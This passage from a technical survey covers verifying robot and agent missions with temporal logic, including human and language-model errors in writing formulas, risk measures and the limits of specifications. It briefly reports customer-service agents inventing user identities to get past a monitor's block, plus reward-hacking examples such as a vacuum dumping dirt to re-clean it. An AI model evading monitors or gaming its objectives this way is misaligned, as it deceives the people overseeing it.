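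The second obstacle is that COOL-MC assumes the policy chooses its action from the current state alone, but a language-model agent usually reads a growing record of everything it has seen and done. Treating each record as a separate state would restore the Markov property but create too many states to check. With only ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ different records after 20 steps.

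Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on LLM agent safety and found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Realistic software tasks may take hundreds of actions. Methods that check a plan before the agent starts need a fixed, finite workflow, but most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

ProbGuard and AgentGuard instead learn a model from the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard estimates a Markov chain from recorded runs and raises an alarm when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. AgentGuard updates an MDP while the agent works and runs probabilistic model checking on it. Even when the calculation on such a model is exact, the result is closer to a forecast than a proof, because the model's states are simplified and its probabilities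 are estimated.

Sampling can still be used when no model exists, because it treats the agent and its memory as a black box. The same 299 runs without a failure are enough for the 1% bound, but the tasks must be independent and resemble those the agent will meet later. A new version of the language model requires a new test.

Testers also have to measure whether agents finish their tasks without violations, as "not crash until goal" requires. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past a blocked step.

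## Experiments on whether people and language models get the formula right

A model checker takes the formula as given. If the owner of the delivery robot wants no crashes at all but writes ¬crash U goal, the checker correctly computes the probability of a different mission, one that allows crashes after the robot reaches the goal. Researchers have tested how well people judge rules that someone else wrote, how well they read and write formulas, and how well language models translate English into temporal logic.

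### Approving rules for a robot

Papers on robot control often describe temporal formulas as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none reported testing the claim with anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test of their own with 62 adults. Most came from the general public, and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that applies mathematical logic to system design. Participants saw the map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of rules in STL, the relative of LTL with explicit time intervals. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win for blue. They could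 choose between three answers:

- the rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins;
- the rules are invalid, because no plan can obey them;
- the rules are invalid, because some plan obeys them and still loses.

Each participant judged 30 rule sets drawn at random from 60. The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would score 33% on average, but always answering "valid" would score 50%, because half of the 60 rule sets were valid.

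Participants did lean towards approval. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but when the rules allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that some participants stopped as soon as they had found one winning plan. But rules $\varphi$ are valid only if every path that satisfies them wins:

$$\forall \pi:\quad \pi \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \models \textit{win}.$$

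A single plan can refute this by losing but can't prove it by winning. In a safety review, approving bad rules is usually worse than rejecting good ones, which only wastes time.

Unfamiliar symbols do not fully explain the low scores. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Scores rose only weakly with knowledge of formal methods (correlation 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field best were very confident, about equally so in their right and wrong answers.

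### Making people draw example runs

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these judgements with active learning, in which learners work on a problem instead of only reading about it. They gave 55 people ten pairs each of a map and a rule set. A robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid.

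One group answered without drawing anything first. The other two groups had to draw runs on the map before answering, and each run had to obey the rules. They drew three winning runs before answering "valid" and one losing run before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked that each run obeyed the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
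| draw runs, no check | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| draw runs, software check | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Excluding participants who gave up left only about 15 people per group, so the 95% confidence interval for the five-point difference between the first and last groups runs from roughly −6 to 16 points. Drawing runs may therefore help moderately, but even after a 16-point gain, people would misjudge more than one rule set in five.

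When the rules were invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn runs that obeyed the rules. This suggests that they understood the rules well enough to follow them but took a few winning runs as proof that the rules were valid, which would explain why the method helped so little. One participant took a better approach by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught.

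It would be a mistake to conclude from the two headline scores, 45% and 65%, that people had become better at the task. With two answers instead of three, guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose participants know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess evenly among $m$ answers on the rest. Their accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

An accuracy of 45% with three answers gives $k \approx 0.18$, and the "answer only" group's 62% gives $k = 0.24$. The correction removes most of the difference between the two scores, but it is rough because the participants in 2023 did not guess evenly. The second experiment also used a different game and longer rules, and its analysis excluded eight people who had given up. The bias towards approval did not recur in 2024, when accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules.

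### What people take "until" to mean

Both experiments required people to think about every run that a set of rules allows. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked the simpler question of what one short formula means. They did so after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist introducing LTL made a mistake that the rest of the audience missed. They first collected questions and typical errors from 90 students, then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. All of those tested had some previous experience with LTL.

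Many participants took "until" to mean "weak until". They thought "red until blue" was true of a run in which the red light stays on forever and the blue light never comes on. About half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers. Someone with this misconception would believe that a robot waiting in the corridor forever satisfies ¬crash U goal.

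A smaller number thought that the first condition has to end when the second begins, which "until" in LTL never requires. The talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) showed that everyday English encourages this reading in some sentences but not in others. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not suggest that the robot leaves at that moment.

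Under this second misreading, ¬crash U goal would require the robot to crash when it reaches the goal. Hardly anyone would believe that, so meaningful labels can help readers avoid some mistakes, though they can also cause others. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the specification language Z, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real objects.

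Writing formulas proved harder than reading them. One task was to express "the red light is on in exactly one state". Fifteen students and several researchers made the same type of error, for example

$$\mathsf{F}(\textit{red} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{red}),$$

where X means "in the next state". This formula also accepts a run in which the red light flashes several times before it goes off for good. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

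Another common mistake was to put an unnecessary "always" inside until. For the delivery robot, this gives (G ¬crash) U goal. Unless the robot starts at the goal, this formula forbids crashes forever, including after the delivery. Specialists can also misread such formulas. Greenman and colleagues describe the similar formula (G red) U ¬red as unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever the red light is off at the start.

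Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the work to five more groups. Three of these answered questions about a version of LTL for runs that end. The table combines both studies and gives the share of wrong answers:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
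| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 40 students on a course about planning agents | 16% | 21–25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on the logic | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners before their first lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students on the same course after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The rows are roughly comparable, because the groups answered different questions and many of the symposium's attendees had only 15 minutes. In every row, participants made more errors writing formulas than reading them. Participants in the 2024 study made even fewer errors when they only had to decide whether a given run satisfied a formula. The symposium group got 8% of these questions wrong and the planning students 2–3%.

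*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor built from the list of known errors. The tutor starts from a correct formula and produces wrong answers by applying typical mistakes, such as omitting an "always", so a learner's wrong choice points to a particular misconception. After five wrong answers, the tutor explains the most likely one. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing "always" was the most common problem. The paper doesn't compare these users with people who learned LTL in another way, so it doesn't show how much the tutor helps.

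### Translation by language models

Since people find writing formulas difficult, researchers have tried to leave it to language models. A benchmark for this task pairs English sentences with reference formulas. Comparing the text of two formulas would be too strict, because different formulas can have the same meaning. For example, goal ∨ (¬crash ∧ X(¬crash U goal)) is equivalent to ¬crash U goal. The better test is whether any path satisfies one formula but not the other. An answer $\varphi$ is equivalent to the reference $\psi$ exactly if

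$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi \quad\text{and}\quad \psi \wedge \neg\varphi$$

are both unsatisfiable. A program such as Spot can decide this with automata. If the reference is ¬crash U goal and the language model writes G ¬crash ∧ F goal, the path start, goal, crash satisfies only the reference, so the answer counts as wrong.

This score is all or nothing, and it depends on every conceivable path, even those impossible in the user's model. In the five-state model, for example, the robot cannot crash after reaching the goal, so this wrong translation would do no harm.

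In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) scored five language models on whether their formulas were equivalent to the correct ones. They generated most of their 1,475 formulas at random, turned all of them into stiff English with fixed rules, and had three language models rephrase each sentence, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 68% correct from instructions alone and 69% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 reached 63% and 67%, and the weakest model 45% and 47%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, but the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

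These results probably understate how well language models handle ordinary missions. The largest formulas had 80 operators and labels, while ¬crash U goal has four. Newer models may also do better. Some of the English sentences were faulty too. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. The review could only raise the scores, because they did not review faulty sentences that at least one model had translated into the reference formula.

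To translate real instructions, a system must also match their wording to the labels of a particular model. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with instructions for a warehouse, a city with traffic lights and a search-and-rescue operation. In one instruction, "long chair" has to be matched to the label *bench*. Existing systems were very accurate when the sentences contained placeholders such as "prop_1", but much less accurate when they had to find the right labels themselves.

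Bayat and colleagues found a similar drop. When they replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a vehicle's map, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% of the instructions correctly. The later steps were far more reliable. Their software computed controllers for 97% of the correct translations that it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

### Why valid syntax is not enough

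A program can easily check whether a formula is well formed. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system that forces its output to follow the grammar of LTL. About 94% of its formulas were well formed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. The older model GPT-4o, with five examples in the prompt, produced a well-formed formula in 78% of cases and an equivalent one in 15%.

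Two further checks are whether any path satisfies the formula and whether any path violates it. About 86% of the system's formulas passed all three checks. If all the correct formulas were among these, 58% of the system's output passed every check but had the wrong meaning.

None of these checks uses information about what the person wanted. The query `Pmax=? [ !"goal" U "crash" ]`, which has the two labels swapped, passes all of them, although it computes the highest probability of crashing before reaching the goal. In the five-state model, it returns 0.10 and selects the ramp, the most dangerous route. An attentive user would probably notice the low number. If the language model instead wrote weak until, the highest probability would be 1, and the user might be pleased with the result.

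Wrong translations can look reasonable. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models handled most requirements written in ordinary prose well, but often reversed one if-then condition. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, and the models often formalised just one half of it.

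### Translating the formula back

One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. The software by Bayat and colleagues does this with fixed rules before it computes a controller, but they have not yet measured how many wrong translations users notice. In experiments, readers make fewer mistakes than writers, which favours this approach, but participants in the capture-the-flag study were no better at judging rules written in English than rules written as formulas.

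Back-translation also works poorly for until, because its fixed rules turn $a$ U $b$ into "$a$ holds until $b$ holds". A user who thinks of weak until will confirm that sentence without noticing the difference. A more useful text for the delivery robot would be: "The robot must reach the goal at some point and must not crash before then. It may crash afterwards."

A computer can carry out a similar check without a user. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, back into English and then into logic again. In all 64 cases, the last formula was equivalent to the first. The later translations therefore lost little of the first formula's meaning, but a requirement that the model misunderstood at the start could pass the same test. The formulas also describe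 single states and have no temporal operators.

### Comparing several translations

Hall and Eiers also had the language model translate each requirement five times and used a solver to compare the results. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the five formulas were not all equivalent. In an example with a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, the formulas differed on whether the two limits were allowed. The solver supplied such borderline values, the language model rewrote the requirement to remove the ambiguity, and the new translations were equivalent in all 12 cases.

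Disagreement between the language model's outputs is a useful warning, but the outputs may agree only because they all rest on the same assumption. In this system, the language model also resolves the ambiguity, and the engineer reviews the new wording afterwards. Asking the engineer directly whether exactly 33 °C is acceptable would be safer, because the answer depends on the patient's safety rather than on the usual meaning of the sentence.

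Concrete cases also help language models correct their answers. Hall and Eiers asked a language model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback, 55% of the answers passed verification. This rose to 80% when the feedback identified the violated requirements, and to 98.5% when it also included a specific state in which the answer was wrong.

### Asking about example paths

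People may find it easier to judge a concrete path than a formula. In the method Prasad and colleagues presented in 2026, a language model generates several candidate formulas, and a program adds variants with typical mistakes. The program then searches for a path that satisfies one candidate and violates another, and the user judges whether that path is acceptable, without having to read any formulas. The program discards candidates that conflict with the user's answers.

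For the delivery robot, two questions are enough to separate three candidates:

| Path | ¬crash U goal | ¬crash W goal | G ¬crash ∧ F goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| start, goal, crash, crash, … | true | true | false |
| start, parked, parked, … | false | true | false |

An owner who accepts the first path and rejects the second wants ordinary until. One who accepts both wants weak until, and one who rejects both wants the strongest formula. If the owner rejects the first path but accepts the second, the program reports that none of the three candidates is right.

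Prasad and colleagues tried the method with people who knew almost nothing about LTL. With three to nine candidate formulas, participants had to classify a median of between 8 and 13 paths. This is a reasonable effort for a mission that a robot will carry out many times. These figures don't measure how often people arrived at the formula they wanted, which matters more.

Testing a formula on example paths can miss a fault if the paths are poorly chosen. English and colleagues supply one satisfying and one violating path with every formula in their benchmark, so that a system can test its own translations. If the two paths were "start, goal, goal, …" and "start, crash, crash, …", all three candidates in the table would pass. Participants in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues also often drew runs that could not reveal the fault.

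### Learning a formula from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do. Tumova and colleagues describe learning from good and sometimes bad examples as one of the two main ways to obtain a temporal formula. They cite two projects that learned LTL formulas from demonstrations (Shah and colleagues, 2018; Chou and colleagues, 2022) but do not report how often the learned formulas matched what the demonstrator wanted.

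Learning a formula from demonstrations is difficult because many formulas fit the same demonstrations. Suppose the owner steers the robot along the detour three times, and each path is start, corridor, goal. These paths satisfy ¬crash U goal, but they also satisfy ¬goal U corridor, which would forbid the ramp, and F goal, which allows the robot to crash and then continue to the goal. A learning program needs a further preference, such as one for short formulas, and the shortest of these three is F goal. A bad example in which the robot crashes and then reaches the goal would rule out F goal. The owner can provide this example in a simulator without damaging the robot.

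A person still has to approve the learned formula, which may be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one that combines limits on a position and a speed during intervals such as 470 to 491. The papers that presented such formulas as interpretable had never tested that claim on people.

### Does any of this apply to a single until?

Defenders of temporal logic can object that the two experiments with grid games tested something much harder than "not crash until goal". That formula has four symbols, while the rule sets had 17 to 49 in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second, which did not use "until". The participants also worked by hand, although winning is easy to write as a formula, so a program could have searched for a run that satisfies $\varphi \wedge \neg\textit{win}$ and shown it to them. Hurley and colleagues chose such a simple goal because the experiment needed correct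 answers. The goal stood in for intentions that are harder to write down, for which no program could perform this search.

The objection is fair for the scores of 45% and 65%, which are weak evidence of how well people understand one short formula. But about half of the students also misread the short formula "red until blue". Neither grid experiment found a significant effect of rule length, although even the shortest rule sets were several times as long as a formula with a single "until".

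A violating path helps most when the formula is right and the policy is wrong, or when the formula forbids something the person wants. It does not help when the formula allows too much. Greenman and colleagues point out that the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way, in which case there is no counterexample. For instance, a robot that waits in the corridor forever satisfies ¬crash W goal with probability 1, so the model checker finds no violating path.

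To find out whether a formula allows too much, users need to see paths that satisfy it but that they might reject. A model checker can look for these as well:

```
Pmax=? [ (!"crash" U "goal") & (F "crash") ]
```

If the result is above 0, some run counts as a success even though it includes a crash, for example on the way home. Hurley and colleagues suggest a similar aid for STL, in which a program generates runs that only just satisfy the rules and shows them to the user.

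With this kind of query, the user has to think of the possible problem first. The candidate-formula method partly avoids this, because the program takes the likely misunderstandings from a list. Neither approach covers mistakes about the probabilistic part of a query. For example, none of these experiments tested whether people know which policies a threshold such as `P>=0.99` covers.

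## Which human requirements a formula can and cannot hold

Even if the delivery robot's owner has checked every example path and is satisfied that ¬crash U goal is the formula she meant, the formula still puts a scraped wall and a broken leg in the same category, and it doesn't require the robot to serve all wards equally well. Engineers can address some of these limitations with numerical penalties or a richer logic. Others depend on what counts as a crash and how many crashes are acceptable, which people have to decide before the model checker can compute anything.

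### Severity and rare disasters

A satisfaction probability measures how often failures occur, but not how severe they are. Suppose a hospital robot can use a corridor or cross a stair landing. On either route, 1% of trips end in an accident. In the corridor, the accident is always a scraped wall, which costs €200. On the landing, one accident in a hundred is instead a fall onto somebody below, which the hospital assumes would cost €1 million. If a porter walks beside the robot on the landing, at €100 per trip, every accident that would have been a fall is a scraped wall instead.

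| Route | Success probability | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.99 | €2 | €200 |
| landing, alone | 0.99 | €101.98 | €10,198 |
| landing, with porter | 0.99 | €102 | €300 |

A Pmax query cannot distinguish between these routes. PRISM and Storm can also minimise expected cost, which is lower for the corridor. But if the corridor is closed, sending the robot across the landing alone has the lowest expected cost, by two cents, because the average spreads one terrible accident over 10,000 trips.

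The last column shows a risk measure called conditional value at risk. For a total cost $C$ and a share $\alpha$ of the worst trips, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_t\Big(t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-t,\,0)\big]\Big).$$

It clearly favours the porter. Minimising it takes more computation than minimising expected cost, because the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far, which the model's states must then include.

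Some people will refuse to put a price on an injury. They can set a separate limit for each degree of harm instead. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that calls for mathematical safety guarantees for AI systems, describe this as a societal risk curve, which fixes how often per year events of each magnitude may happen. A multi-objective query can express the same idea per trip:

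```
multi(Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ],
      P<=0.01 [ F "scrape" ], P<=0.000001 [ F "injury" ])
```

The unaccompanied robot on the landing exceeds the injury limit by a factor of 100, so this query rules it out without assigning a penalty to injury. The model needs only two additional labels.

### Priorities and exceptions

Missions often combine rules of unequal importance. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that must reach its destination within a set time, obey the speed limit, keep a safe distance at all times and "by all means avoid severe collisions". If an engineer joins these goals with "and", the formula becomes false as soon as another driver cuts in too close. Every action then has a satisfaction probability of zero, including the one that avoids the collision.

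Rakow treats the mission as a prioritised list of goals instead. The program can compare policies by the most important goal and use the others only to break ties, much as the office robots ranked their aims when they found a door closed. In the five-state model, the program chooses crawling if "no crash" ranks above "delivery".

Under a strict ranking, however, even the smallest increase in risk outweighs every delivery. If crawling had a crash probability of one in a billion, the robot would wait in the corridor forever. Designers can avoid this by setting a limit for the higher-ranked goal and maximising the lower-ranked one, but then they have to choose the limit.

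For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with a partial ranking. Each rule has a measure of how badly a run violates it. Run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $y$ violates more. If avoiding injury ranks above obeying lane markings, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist does better than one that stays in its lane and hits her. Designers may leave two rules, such as punctuality and quietness, unranked if they see no reason to prefer either.

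Exceptions are easy to write down if somebody can list them. "Stay out of the stairwell unless the fire alarm is on" is G(*stairwell* → *alarm*). Rules about what to do after breaking another rule cause more trouble. Suppose the robot must never block the fire exit, but must call a porter at once if it does:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{blocked} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\textit{blocked} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\textit{call}).$$

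If a formula requires that a robot never block the exit and that it call if it does, the second requirement has no effect. A robot that never blocks the exit satisfies it automatically, and one that has blocked the exit has already violated the whole formula, whether or not it calls.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a notation for such cases. O(¬*blocked*) means that the robot ought not to block the exit, and O(*call* | *blocked*) means that it ought to call if it has blocked the exit. In a common interpretation, the second statement is true if the robot calls in the best of the runs in which it blocks the exit. This is again a ranking, so an engineer can approximate it by giving the model checker the two halves of the formula as separate objectives, in order of importance.

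Whatever logic it is written in, a formula contains only the exceptions that someone thought to include. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) that traffic rules contain many exceptions and sometimes conflict, and that drivers interpret them in context. Rule 163 of the British Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible, but not to cut in. A learner driver picks up the right moment from an instructor, but a formula has to specify a distance or a time.

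### Fairness, privacy and other comparisons

LTL cannot express some requirements that concern several runs at once. Suppose a robot carries either medicine or paperwork and can go left or right, and the hospital wants to prevent anyone from inferring the contents from the route. A robot that always goes left and a robot that always goes right both meet this requirement, so an LTL formula that accepts both must be true of all four combinations of contents and route. A robot that goes left with medicine and right with paperwork produces only two of those combinations, so it also satisfies the formula, even though its route reveals what it is carrying.

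Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for runs, so it can express the missing condition:

$$\forall \pi\;\forall \pi'.\;\; \mathsf{G}\,(\textit{left}_{\pi} \leftrightarrow \textit{left}_{\pi'}).$$

In any two runs, the robot must be on the left at the same steps. If chance also affects the route, engineers have to compare each route's probability when the robot carries medicine with its probability when it carries paperwork.

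Fairness between groups requires a similar comparison. Suppose 80% of requests come from the east ward, where the robot succeeds with probability 0.99, and 20% from the west ward, where it succeeds with probability 0.90. The overall success probability is 0.972, which doesn't reveal the difference between wards. PCTL can compare each ward's probability with a fixed number, but not with the other ward's probability. An extension called HyperPCTL can express the requirement that the two probabilities lie within 0.02 of each other. For a given policy, two ordinary queries and a subtraction are also enough to check this.

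Meeting the equal-service requirement may not help anyone. If the route to the west ward cannot be improved, the robot can comply only by lowering the east ward's success probability to 0.92, which reduces the overall success probability to 0.916. Requiring a success probability of at least 0.90 for every ward would avoid this and needs only ordinary PCTL, but it would still allow the original inequality. Both requirements can be written as precise formulas, but choosing between them is an ethical decision.

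*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of another comparison, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Suppose 2% of patients fall while fetching their own medicine, and 0.5% trip over a robot that fetches it for them. An absolute limit of 0.1% on falls would forbid the robot, although using it would prevent three quarters of the falls.

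An owner may also want to be able to call the robot back to its dock at any time. This requirement concerns what the robot could do, even on runs where nobody calls it. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that LTL cannot express such a requirement but computation tree logic (CTL) can, with the formula AG EF *dock*. The formula means that on all paths, at every point, some continuation leads to the dock.

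### What counts as a crash

All these formulas depend on labels, and somebody has to decide what each label means. For "crash", they must decide whether to count a near miss, a damaged parcel, or a pedestrian who jumps aside in fright.

The formula ¬crash U goal stays the same whatever counts as a crash, but the best policy can change. Suppose that on 10% of its attempts at "go", the delivery robot reaches the goal but frightens somebody on the way. If this does not count as a crash, the detour is best, with a success probability of 0.941. If it does, "go" succeeds in only 70% of attempts, and always taking the detour succeeds with probability 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. The ramp, at 0.90, is then the best route, provided that it frightens nobody.

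Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers have handled such decisions for road traffic. A German rule forbids drivers who change lanes while overtaking to endanger anyone behind them. To formalise this rule in the proof assistant Isabelle, a team first had to define "endangered" precisely. Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, did the same for the "reasonable care" that the law expects of drivers. They wrote five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, and defined the minimum safe distance mathematically. Critics objected that these rules only keep the car from causing accidents and do not ensure that it avoids them altogether. A proof that the car follows the rules cannot settle this objection, because the dispute is about which events the rules should forbid.

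Some conditions depend on people's perceptions. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that people will trust an autonomous system only if they also perceive it as safe. A robot that always stops ten centimetres short of a patient never crashes, but it may frighten the patient into avoiding the corridor. Designers could define a label for distances under a metre, since sensors can measure distance, but distance is only a rough indicator of fear. Someone used to the robot may not mind it coming that close, while someone with poor eyesight may be startled at two metres.

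A sensor also has to detect the event. If a bumper sensor registers a share $d$ of real crashes and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of other trips, the recorded crash rate is

$$r = d\,p + f\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true rate. With $d = 0.8$, $f = 0.001$ and a true rate of 5%, the log shows 4.1%. With a true rate of 0.1%, it shows 0.18%, and more than half of the recorded crashes are false alarms. More trials make the recorded rate more precise but don't bring it closer to the true one.

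Optimisation can make such errors worse. Suppose a neural network detects frightened people from camera images, catching 95% of cases in a lit hall but only 50% in a dark passage. The robot frightens someone on 2% of trips through the hall and 3% of trips through the passage. The recorded rates are 1.9% and 1.5%, so a policy optimised on a model built from these records sends the robot through the passage, where it frightens people more often.

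Dalrymple and colleagues, who want to allow neural networks as a source of labels, discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, by which a measure that works well in normal conditions may stop working once a system optimises for it. Their partial remedy is to define safety for the whole system. An engineer may be unable to define formally when a camera has recognised a pedestrian correctly, but can still define a collision by the positions of the car and the pedestrian. The model should then include recognition errors as a possible cause of collisions.

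### Who accepts the remaining failures

A threshold of 0.99 allows an average of ten failures in 1,000 missions. A robot that only just meets it has about a 0.00004 chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure. The acceptable number of failures depends on their consequences, since ten late parcels may be trivial while ten injuries may be intolerable.

It also matters whether a failure limit applies per mission or per hour. If a mission takes five minutes, a 1% failure probability per mission means an 11% chance of at least one failure in an hour of continuous work. To keep the hourly chance at 1%, the failure probability per mission can be no more than about 0.08%. Sogokon and colleagues quote a US aviation document that measures fatalities per 100,000 flight hours and recommends that rules for drones be no stricter than the fatality rates accepted in general aviation. Using the same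 unit allows drones to be compared with small aeroplanes, but it does not show that the comparison is fair, because many of the people who die in small aeroplanes chose to fly, unlike a person under a falling drone.

A probability per mission also does not specify who bears the risk. Suppose that on each trip the robot has a 0.1% chance of hitting the person closest to it. A night porter who is closest on 250 trips a year has a 22% chance of being hit during the year, compared with 0.1% for a visitor who is closest on only one trip. Engineers can add a limit for each person if the model records who is nearby, but someone with the authority to set that limit still has to choose it.

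Dalrymple and colleagues say that the public should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation. Ammann lists the legitimacy of these choices among the open problems of ARIA's programme and suggests drawing on social choice theory and on bargaining solutions, which are mathematical rules for combining several parties' preferences. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces funding for six teams, from fields including law, economics and philosophy, to work on the link between specifications and society's values. A bargaining rule can select a threshold once it has a list of parties and their preferences, but it cannot determine whether the porter is on that list or whether he may refuse.

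### Can anyone prove that the formula is the right one?

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) argues that a verified agent can still fail to do what people want. A verification theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\varphi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The assumptions $\varphi$ may be false, as when the model omits a locked door, or the agent may satisfy $\psi$ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable.

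One example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, the best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

The two faults can also combine. Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes that corridors are empty at night, so the robot's policy is to drive at full speed. One night a nurse has to leap out of its way. The robot reaches the goal without a crash, so it satisfies the formula, but it behaves badly because the assumption was false.

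Russell and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the specification itself. Proving that every run satisfying $\psi$ is desirable would require a formal definition of "desirable", just as the capture-the-flag experiment needed one of "winning". This would raise the original question again, because someone would have to ask whether the new definition captures what people want.

The argument rules out a proof, but evidence is still possible. An owner who has judged many varied example paths has better reason to trust a formula than one who has judged none. A proof is also possible relative to a standard that people have already accepted, such as a regulation or a stated set of preferences.

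Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show how far the latter can go. They assume a person who can write down a reward function $R$ and a robot that acts optimally for its own reward function $R'$. If $\mathrm{OPT}(R)$ is the set of optimal policies for $R$, the robot is exactly aligned with the person when

$$\mathrm{OPT}(R') \subseteq \mathrm{OPT}(R).$$

Checking that the person's favourite policy is also optimal for the robot would not be enough, because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the most harmful one.

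Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can establish exact alignment when the person's and the robot's reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester can, for example, ask for the robot's rewards in some states or its preferences between paths, but asking only which action it would take is not enough. For a person who cannot state a reward function, they offer an approximate method and leave many questions to later research. The proofs therefore cover whether a robot matches a person's stated values, but whether those values match what the person wants remains open.

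### The case for an explicit formula

Defenders of formal specifications can accept the argument of Russell and colleagues and reply that every other way of instructing a machine has the same weakness. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, describe a fleet of self-driving cars that learns from a sensible-looking reward:

$$R = c_s R_{\text{safety}} + c_u R_{\text{usefulness}} + c_c R_{\text{comfort}}.$$

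The safety term penalises accidents, the usefulness term penalises driving below the legal speed, and the comfort term penalises jerky movement. The designers forgot to reward carrying passengers, so in the imagined outcome the cars all stop until the confused passengers get out. They then lock their doors and drive empty along the motorway, smoothly and at exactly the speed limit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose an "alignment verifier", which may be a person, to judge whether whole sequences of events are in people's interest. They prove that a policy learned in a simulator can be checked in reasonable time with such a verifier. A person would reject the empty cars. But they also imagine a chatbot that tries to make people happy by slowly making them less intelligent. A person reading its conversations might not notice the decline for a generation. The verifier's judgment therefore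 depends on what the sequences show, just as a formula depends on its labels.

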